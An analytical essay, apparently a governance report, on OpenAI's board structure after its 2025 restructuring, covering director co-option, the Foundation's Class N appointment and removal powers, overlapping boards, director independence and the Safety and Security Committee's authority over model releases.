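Christiano is the hardest of the new directors to explain as a commercial choice. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) noted that he joined while AI leaders were warning that progress was outpacing safety. He has a full seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

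Its announcement linked Christiano's appointment to commitments made during the reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but did not credit either office with suggesting Christiano. The board may still have wanted another safety specialist partly because officials were watching. That would be an outside influence on selection that the research on listed companies hardly considers.

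The rule that Ferri and colleagues studied would require a listed company to disclose who recommended its independent directors. The nonprofit has no such duty. Listing the business on a stock market would not obviously create one, because the nonprofit would remain a separate charity with no shares to sell.

### How co-opted is the board?

Altman became chief executive in 2019 and again in November 2023, so co-option can be measured from either date. Both dates give the same result for every board since the settlement, because D'Angelo is the only director other than Altman who was on the board before either date. On 9 September 2026, co-option was 0.82, about one standard deviation above the average in Coles and colleagues' sample.

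Co-option was much lower on the board that dismissed Altman. Only one of its six members, Toner, had joined after Altman became chief executive, so co-option was 0.17, almost one standard deviation below average. As the research would lead one to expect, a board with few co-opted directors dismissed its chief executive, and its replacement has many.

The figure for the initial board depends on whether Taylor and Summers, whom both sides had accepted in the November 2023 settlement, count as co-opted. It is 2 of 3 if they do and 0 of 3 if they don't, so it is almost meaningless. The choice matters much less by September 2026, when Summers had left and 8 of the 11 directors were co-opted even without counting Taylor.

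Weighting directors by length of service, as Coles and colleagues do in one version of their measure, also lowers the result. D'Angelo has served since 2018 and Altman, with a gap, since 2015. The weighted figure for September 2026 is roughly 0.4 if Altman's early years count and a little under 0.6 if his service starts in March 2024. Both are above the sample's average of 0.31, but by less than the unweighted figure is. The weighting makes sense if long-serving directors have more influence, which is plausible for D'Angelo.

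Two of the changes since 2023 lowered the co-option figure in a misleading way. When Simo left the board for a management job in 2025, co-option fell slightly, from 8 of 10 directors to 7 of 9, but someone who had supervised Altman now worked for him. There is no sign that she had the job in mind while she was on the board, but other directors could see that a seat might lead to a job. Co-option fell again when Summers resigned, even though D'Angelo had suggested him and Microsoft's president had considered him a risk to Altman.

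### Toner and D'Angelo

Toner does not fit the theory well. By the dates alone, she was the director most likely to be loyal to Altman, who had been chief executive for more than two years when OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021. OpenAI described the appointment as a sign of its dedication to safe deployment, and Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. Two years later she voted to remove both Altman and Brockman from the board.

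The measure misclassifies Brockman in the other direction. It does not count him as co-opted, because he was on the board before Altman became chief executive, but he resigned from the company on the day Altman lost his job. The three remaining directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever, had all joined before Altman took over, and all voted to dismiss him. Co-option therefore classifies three of the five directors correctly. Classifying them by whether they worked for OpenAI gets four right, with Sutskever the only exception. Coles and colleagues, by contrast, found that co-option explained more than the usual measure of independence.

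Five people are too few to count against a study of 1,500 companies, and the study's measure describes whole boards and average tendencies. Coles and colleagues also tested whether boards dismiss chief executives after poor stock returns, whereas OpenAI was thriving commercially in November 2023 and its directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them. The research on stock returns does not show whether co-opted directors are slower to act on dishonesty.

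Toner's case suggests why a co-opted director might not be loyal to the chief executive. Her career at Georgetown and her professional interest in AI risk did not depend on Altman's approval. Much the same could be said of Kolter and Christiano, who count as co-opted only because of when they joined. A director's willingness to oppose the chief executive may depend as much on what the director stands to lose as on who was in charge when the director was appointed.

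But Toner's independence put her seat at risk. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther (1998) in which each director privately forms an opinion of the chief executive, and anyone who speaks up against him may lose their seat if the others disagree. Directors with doubts therefore have reason to keep quiet until they know that most of the board agrees. This resembles OpenAI in the autumn of 2023, when Toner was facing possible removal and Sutskever shared his memo about Altman only with the three outside directors. A board can therefore become friendlier to its chief executive through departures as well as appointments, and co-option does not measure why directors left.

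Unlike Toner, D'Angelo was on the board before Altman became chief executive, so Coles and colleagues would expect him to be the most effective kind of supervisor. Yet he helped negotiate Altman's return and has worked with him for the three years since. The measure gives him the same label throughout, even if his opinion of Altman has changed.

D'Angelo was the only independent director on the September 2026 board who had served before Altman's return. Even under the simple majority rule that applied in 2023, dismissing Altman would have taken six of the eleven votes. D'Angelo would have needed five more, all from directors who had joined since Altman came back.

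## The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors since 2025

Until 28 October 2025, the nonprofit's directors governed OpenAI's business through a small company that the nonprofit owned. The restructuring that day gave the business its own board, which manages the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation has the right to choose the board's directors because it holds all of the Class N common stock, a special class of shares in the company.

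The Foundation's Class N stock is separate from its ordinary investment. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent, and that of investors and current and former employees at 47 percent. The other shareholders have no vote on appointing directors, whereas in an ordinary Delaware corporation they could outvote a 26 percent holder at every election.

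According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the company's certificate of incorporation authorises 17,870,000,001 common shares. The final 1 in that number suggests that Class N consists of a single share. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also refers to "a special share of Class N stock".

### The plan that would have ended nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed a very different structure, in which a public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI policy groups, describes the nonprofit's role under that plan as no more than a minority shareholder's. The campaign opposed the restructuring,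 but its statement is useful because it cites the certificate directly.

Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the company valuation used. Under the usual rules, a shareholder with a stake that size could not have elected any directors without other shareholders' votes.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over the charity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) urged both offices to oppose the plan. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) benefits humanity, which is different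 from building it.

OpenAI changed its plan the next month. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control of the business and that the nonprofit would also become a significant shareholder. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Not For Private Gain was still dissatisfied, because the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation owe no primary duty to its mission unless its certificate of incorporation creates one. OpenAI's final certificate creates that duty only for safety and security decisions.

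| | Until October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people governing the business | The nonprofit's directors, who govern it themselves | Shareholders, under the usual rules | The Foundation alone |
| Who can remove them | The nonprofit's directors | Shareholders, under the usual rules | The Foundation, or other shareholders within limits |
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | Never; directors balance the two | On safety and security decisions |
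| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, as reported in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, as reported | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

On appointments, the 2025 structure is much closer to the old one than to the December 2024 proposal. But the nonprofit's directors have lost the power to settle business questions themselves. If they dislike a contract or a pricing decision, they can only replace the company's directors or threaten to. Safety and security are the exception, because a Foundation committee has its own authority there.

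### What Class N allows the Foundation to do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but does not describe that power as "sole". Delaware's terms are the same. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* omits this distinction and reports that the nonprofit alone could appoint and remove directors.

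Because only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, the remaining directors cannot fill a vacant seat. The Foundation's board can also remove a company director by its own vote and name a successor, without calling a shareholders' meeting.

The memorandum limits the Foundation's choice. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and the company's board decides who meets that standard. The company must also have a Nominating & Governance Committee made up of independent directors. At most companies, such a committee draws up the list of candidates. If OpenAI's does too, the Foundation might only approve names the company proposes. In a September update, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that the committee existed or of who sat on it.

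The right to appoint directors would be worth little if the company could create new voting shares or rewrite its certificate. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, the company therefore needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of the certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
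- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, or give that vote to existing shares
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The rule on voting shares has an exception for Class B common stock. The company can authorise more Class B shares, and issue them to pay for acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. This suggests that Class B shares carry a vote on the election of directors, because the exception would otherwise be unnecessary. Since the Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors, the Class B vote may be meant for a time when the Foundation no longer holds Class N shares.

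The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in Class N rights. Delaware has a similar notice requirement. In California the 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

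### Giving up Class N

The Foundation can give up its Class N stock, and under the memorandum its board makes that decision. The company would then no longer need the Foundation's consent for the six kinds of change, because that requirement lasts only as long as the Foundation holds the stock.

It is less clear whether the Foundation would have to give notice before surrendering the stock. The notice clause covers consent to certain changes but does not mention surrender. Surrender would probably count as a change of control, since someone else would then elect the company's directors, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. The Foundation could avoid the question by giving notice anyway, which the attorneys general would probably expect.

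The directors' legal duties to the mission and the public are a stronger protection. Control of OpenAI is worth a great deal to a charity with that mission, so directors who gave it up for nothing would have trouble defending the decision. They could more easily defend trading it for, say, a much larger shareholding, by arguing that the money would do more good than the control.

No one outside the Foundation votes on who is appointed to the company's board. If the meeting rules in the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws still apply, six of the Foundation's eleven directors make a quorum, and four votes at a meeting of six would be enough to appoint a company director.

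### How other shareholders can remove a director

Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove company directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the certificate, reports that this takes a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders, and that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They would have less power under Delaware's default rule, because when one class of shares elects a director, normally only that class can remove the director without cause.

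Not For Private Gain counts the Foundation's 26 percent among the shares that can vote on removing directors, but does not break down the rest by class. Class B shares probably carry voting rights, given the exception for them in the consent rules. The certificate also authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, which may or may not carry the right to vote alongside the common stock. The calculations below assume that each shareholder's share of the vote equals its stake. If some investors' shares carry no vote, the Foundation's share of the vote is larger than its stake.

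OpenAI Group had nine directors in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, counts eleven on the Foundation's board, two of whom have no seat on the company's. Because shareholders can remove only a third of the company's directors at a time, if they removed three in January 2027, they would have to wait until January 2028 to remove three more and until January 2029 to remove the last three. The Foundation would name all nine successors. Neither the memorandum nor Not For Private Gain's account of the certificate mentions any rule against reappointing the people the shareholders had just removed.

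Shareholders can therefore punish individual directors but cannot take over the board. The threat of removal could still influence a director who wants to keep the seat. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors would use this threat against directors they considered too devoted to the mission.

The size of the required majority makes that difficult. Let f be the Foundation's share of the votes, and suppose it votes against removal. The other shareholders hold 1 − f of the votes and need two-thirds of the total, so the proportion of them that must vote for removal is

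(2/3) / (1 − f)

With the Foundation's stake, f, at 0.26, the figure is 0.667 / 0.74, or about 90 percent. Each new share the company sells to someone else dilutes that stake and lowers this percentage.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director it supports |
|---|---|
| More than 33.3 percent | Removal is impossible |
| 26 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent |
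| 15 percent | 78 percent |
| 10 percent | 74 percent |
| 0 percent | 67 percent |

Some dilution has probably happened already. In June 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gave the whole company's value as $852 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. These figures imply a stake of about 23 percent, and a required majority of about 87 percent of the other votes. Both dollar values are rounded, so the percentages are only estimates.

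The warrant could reverse some of the dilution. It gives the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Starting from 26 percent, the Foundation would need new shares equal to about 11 percent of existing shares to reach a third of the votes. Above a third, it could block any director's removal on its own.

With the stakes held at the time of the restructuring, shareholders could not have removed a director over the Foundation's opposition without Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders together held only 47 percent. Even with Microsoft's support, they would have needed about 84 percent of the shares held by employees and other investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023, so a campaign to remove directors friendly to him could easily fall short.

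Low turnout also helps the Foundation. If the rule requires two-thirds of all shares, every share not voted counts against removal. If it requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the Foundation's block becomes a larger part of the vote. In that case, if 80 percent of the other shares voted, 96 percent of those votes would have to favour removal.

### Protecting the mission or the people in charge

The attorneys general negotiated these terms to keep the charity in control of the business, and the terms give it strong protection against investors. A buyer who acquired every share in OpenAI Group except the Foundation's could not appoint any directors, whereas at an ordinary company the same buyer could replace the whole board. The buyer would also need the Foundation's approval to merge the company into another.

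A less flattering explanation is that the Foundation's power was meant to fend off an unwanted takeover. Elon Musk made an unsolicited bid for OpenAI in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, the newspaper gave takeover defence as a possible motive and described such rights as a common way to "entrench the power of founders".

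The timing supports this explanation. In February, OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit while its announced plan was still to end nonprofit control and confine the nonprofit to charitable work. It did not reverse that plan until May, so the mission seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the idea in February. But the attorneys general were already reviewing the restructuring, and OpenAI may have hoped that special votes would satisfy them too. The final terms also go well beyond what a takeover defence requires. OpenAI promised to notify California before weakening its own protection, which a company worried only about Musk would not have needed to do.

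Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected to the arrangement, arguing that the nonprofit would act as a corporate foundation serving the business, while the business would escape the usual accountability to shareholders. He compared the plan to a dual-class share structure, in which founders keep control through shares with extra votes. Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets transferred to new charities.

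As the comparison suggests, outside shareholders can do very little. But unlike a founder who holds special shares, the Foundation's directors cannot legally vote the shares selfishly or sell them for personal profit, and an attorney general can take them to court if they try. That safeguard works only if someone can tell why they chose a particular director, and boards rarely explain such choices in detail.

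OpenAI's new rule for dismissing its chief executive is better evidence of entrenchment than Class N. According to Shopifreaks' report on an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, dismissal has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors since October 2025. Altman is the only employee on the nine-member board, so six of the other eight directors would have to agree, and three could block his dismissal. The rule restrains only directors whom the Foundation itself has appointed. It does not protect the mission from investors, because they could not dismiss a chief executive anyway.

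A reasonable defence of the rule is that a larger majority makes another hasty dismissal like that of 2023 less likely. The Foundation could also get around the rule by replacing company directors who refused to dismiss Altman. But that would require a majority of the Foundation's board to oppose him, and most of its members are also company directors.

Class N stock makes it very hard for investors to defeat the Foundation's board. This protects the mission if the Foundation's directors put it first, but protects the company's managers if the directors are mainly loyal to them and the company. Not For Private Gain similarly says that in the second case, the stock would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It would be good evidence of independence if the Foundation had appointed or removed a company director against Altman's wishes, but no such case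 is publicly known.

### What a public share offering could change

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for an initial public offering (IPO). The company had not decided on a date and said it "may be a while", O'Brien reported. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out 2026, citing the need to put AI safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He also told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

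Because the filing is confidential, the public does not know what OpenAI plans to do with Class N. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Foundation still held the stock and that OpenAI had not amended the company's certificate since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

The Foundation would keep those powers if the company sold shares to the public, because its right to appoint directors depends on holding Class N shares, not on the size of its ordinary stake. But a smaller stake would make it less able to block other shareholders from removing those directors. If new investors bought a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26 percent stake would fall to 23.4 percent, and the majority needed to remove a director would fall from 90 to 87 percent of the other votes. If the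 Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would still appoint every director, but other shareholders with two-thirds of the votes could remove up to three of the nine each year.

The bigger risk to Class N is that companies usually replace their certificate of incorporation and convert preferred shares into common stock when they go public. A new certificate that weakened Class N would require the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. Depending on which shares OpenAI sold, the offering might need approval too. The exception for Class B covers shares issued in acquisitions but not shares sold to the public for cash.

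American stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation has all of those votes, so OpenAI Group might qualify for the exemption if it listed its shares. It would still have to keep a majority-independent board under the memorandum with California.

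Investors may press for changes before they buy shares. In May 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's offering documents for conflicts of interest, partly out of concern for public pension funds (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*). In July, Catherine Bracy argued in Fortune that many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit still controls the company. She wanted the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the governance risks.

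Fuller disclosure would probably help preserve Class N. Investors who knew about Class N when they bought their shares would have little basis for complaining later. But disclosure could also lower the price they would pay, which would give OpenAI a reason to offer them more influence over the board. The Foundation's eleven directors would decide whether to allow that, and nine of them are also directors of the company that would be selling the shares.

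## When the same people sit on both boards

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them also made up the entire board of OpenAI Group PBC: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could observe the company's board but had no vote on it.

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Such a right is a check when one group holds it over another, because a director who neglected the mission would know that someone else could name a replacement. At OpenAI, most of the people who could replace a company director sit on the same company board, and that director has a vote too. The right is therefore of little use unless the directors who sit on both boards are willing to replace each other.

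### How the votes add up

The Foundation has eleven directors, so six votes are a majority. The nine who sit on both boards can decide who sits on either board even if three of them dissent. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, cannot appoint or remove anyone without the support of at least four of those nine. If the removal rule in the 2016 bylaws still applies, any six directors could remove either of them by signing a consent.

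The nonprofit-only directors can decide a Foundation vote when the company's board is closely divided. Suppose the company's directors approve a contract, and the losing side wants the Foundation to replace some of the directors who voted for it. If the directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each, the losing side needs enough nonprofit-only allies to form a majority on the Foundation's board.

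| Vote on the company's board | Nonprofit-only directors needed to outvote the winning side on the Foundation's board |
|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 4 |
| 7 to 2 | 6 |
| 8 to 1 | 8 |
| 9 to 0 | 10 |

When Kolter was the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit board, directors who lost a vote on the company board could never have won on the nonprofit board. Now that Christiano has joined, they could win there after a five-to-four loss if both nonprofit-only directors sided with them. But all four would have to want their colleagues off the board over a disagreement about business. Boards seldom divide that closely, and two nonprofit-only directors can't outvote a unanimous company board.

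Safety is partly an exception because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act on its own authority. But the full board presumably chooses the committee's members, and the directors who sit on both boards could vote to change its powers. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI requires advance notice of any material change to those powers. It also keeps the committee's chair off the company's board, but it does not guarantee that the chair will be Kolter.

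### OpenAI's case for the overlap

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards so that its mission and commercial success would advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". It does not explain the phrase, but two boards with different members could give a chief executive conflicting instructions, and OpenAI had nearly collapsed in 2023 when its board and staff disagreed about who should run it.

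A better argument for dual directors is that they hear the company's plans in its own boardroom, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman had depended on him for much of what they knew. But directors don't need a vote on the company's board to get that information. Kolter, as the committee's chair, has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors regularly receive. The Foundation could give more of its directors the same access without giving them a second set of duties.

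Taylor has also argued that the two organisations have the same interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. The argument holds for the Foundation's grants. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation ended 2025 with $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

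The Foundation might hesitate to slow the company down because of its equity stake. A one percent fall in the stake's value would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than thirty times the roughly $41 million it awarded in grants in 2025. Not For Private Gain similarly worried that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could bias the SSC toward speed when caution would serve the public better. Nonprofit-only directors face this pressure too, because they look after the same charity and shares.

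### Two sets of duties

Directors who sit on both boards owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public when they act for the Foundation. When they act for the company, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. Their two roles should therefore conflict more on ordinary business than on safety and security.

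The company's directors may approve a contract that would be profitable, raises no safety concern and does little for humanity. The Foundation's directors should then ask whether people who approve such contracts ought to keep running the company, and nine of the eleven would be asking this about themselves. Lobbying is a harder example, because the company may profit from weakening a law that would serve the mission. Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

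The group doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate. It wrote that if the directors who sit on both boards turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors is "effectively meaningless". Nobody has shown that they are, but outsiders have few ways to find out under this structure, since the same people would make the same appointments in either case.

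California's remedy is annual training, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, in the duties that dual directors owe to each board. Training can help a director who is unsure which role applies, but it is less useful for one who knowingly favors the company. It is also odd that an officer of the company teaches the Foundation's directors how to be loyal to the Foundation. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

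Critics of the restructuring wanted separate boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the charity and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She compared OpenAI with Californian health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards. The comparison supports a separate board for grantmaking, but it is less helpful on control, since OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to govern the business as well as be funded by it.

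Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to do so by dismissing the chief executive. Still, their failure supports his doubts about the nonprofit's control.

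### Who decides whether a director is independent

Most of the company's directors must be independent, and under the memorandum the company's own board decides which of them are. The directors therefore judge one another's independence, and the memorandum does not require them to abstain when their own is in question.

A footnote to the September update of Not For Private Gain (2026) lists the directors' ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card*, also by critics, adds other ties from evidence in the Musk trial. The table combines both lists for the nine people on the company's board.

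| Director | Reported business tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive; more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI |
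| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | None listed |

A board of nine needs five independent directors. Only three have no listed tie, so the company meets the requirement only if its board counts at least two of the five outsiders with listed ties as independent. OpenAI lists every Foundation director except Altman as independent, which suggests that it accepts all five. Its list of independent directors at the time of the restructuring already included Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* noted.

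Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on this point. A breach would be hard to prove, because the memorandum leaves the judgment to the company's board. The attorney general would probably have to show that the board had made the judgment dishonestly or not at all.

The ties also differ in strength. Vince's bank buys a service from OpenAI and presumably could buy it elsewhere, and the two companies' interests are opposed on price. Taylor's tie is stronger because Sierra builds its own product with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras give him a personal interest in how much OpenAI spends there. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls such transactions self-dealing, but owning the shares does not show that he took part in OpenAI's decision to spend money there. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether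 the policy required him to recuse himself.

A board responsible for a mission also needs a kind of independence that the usual tests do not measure. Those tests exist mainly to protect shareholders from managers, so a director who wants the company to grow passes easily. But the mission may require OpenAI to hold back a profitable model, and several of these directors run businesses that could benefit from getting better models sooner or from more data centres. They could be independent of Altman and still share his commercial reasons for going faster. D'Angelo is the clearest case, because he is the only outside director who joined the board before Altman's return, and he also has two of the listed ties.

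### The second nonprofit-only seat

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board alone. Both attorneys general obtained a promise that a second such director would be in place within a year, by 28 October 2026.

For most of that year OpenAI moved in the other direction. In July it added Vélez and Vince (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), and each joined both boards. Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

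California and Delaware describe the promise differently. California's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the nonprofit would have at least two directors, including the chair, who did not serve on the company's board. The announcement does not include the word "current", but it summarizes a formal Statement of No Objection, whose wording may be closer to California's.

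Christiano's appointment clearly meets the terms Delaware announced. Whether it meets California's depends on when a director has to be "current". If that means October 2025, when the parties signed, Christiano does not qualify, and OpenAI should have moved one of its existing dual directors off the company's board. If it means the deadline, anyone on the Foundation's board at that point would qualify.

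The wording better supports the stricter reading. Only a sitting director can serve on a board, so "current" adds almost nothing if it means a director at the time of the deadline. OpenAI's structure page also said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano had no company seat to transition from. But the looser reading fits the clause's apparent purpose of having a second person at the Foundation who owes no duty to the company's shareholders. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but dismisses it as the bare minimum.

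An existing director would have had the advantage of already knowing the company from the inside, but moving one would not have given the nonprofit-only directors more power. There would have been eight dual directors and two nonprofit-only ones. If the dual directors had split five to three at the company, the losing three could have reached only a five-to-five tie at the Foundation, even with both nonprofit-only directors on their side. If California's attorney general wanted to insist on the stricter reading, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under the memorandum.

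### Christiano's role and recusals

According to the OpenAI Foundation's own announcement, Christiano is a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. That should settle the matter, though other sources conflict with it. Axios reported that he was joining both boards, and in early November 2026 OpenAI's structure page still stated that all current Foundation directors except Kolter would serve on the company's board, which taken literally would include Christiano.

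Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency that evaluates advanced AI models. A footnote to the announcement states that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The recusals therefore apply to his government work and do not limit what he can do at the Foundation. They keep an OpenAI director from evaluating OpenAI or its competitors for the government, but the agency loses his help with evaluations.

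Christiano's stated views are far from typical for a company director. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. On the discussion site LessWrong, where the statement appeared as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

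Readers there questioned whether Christiano would speak out if the board failed. One pointed out that he must have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company in 2021, and had never mentioned it publicly. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it, and said he had no OpenAI equity and had held none when he joined the government. The reader found his full explanation reasonable. Another commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, thought that ties to the company had led safety researchers, both of them included, to behave with less integrity.

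### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. In a February 2025 paper on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversaw major model releases and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved. The 2025 memorandum makes this power broader and more explicit, allowing the committee to require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

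The memorandum also called for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. It also has not explained what counts as a safety or security decision, so it is unclear whether the committee has a say over, for example, a new training method or a military contract.

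The committee relies on the company for information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from different departments, assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. At the same trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

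Changes among the company's safety staff therefore affect what the committee can know. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The *OpenAI Report Card* presents the disbanding as fact, which goes beyond the evidence.

### Who made the decisions in 2026

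| Decision | Who is known to have acted | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of models, before May 2026 | The SSC asked and the company complied | It made the requests |
| Continuing the cyber evaluations, June and July 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Unknown |
| Pausing some training of the Astra model, August 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Releasing Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Presumably approved it |
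| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data before a final review had also ended up delaying models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee does something. It also answers part of Weissman's complaint, although it is unclear whether the delays came before or after he made it. But Kolter did not identify the models, the problems or the length of the delays in the published testimony. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept.

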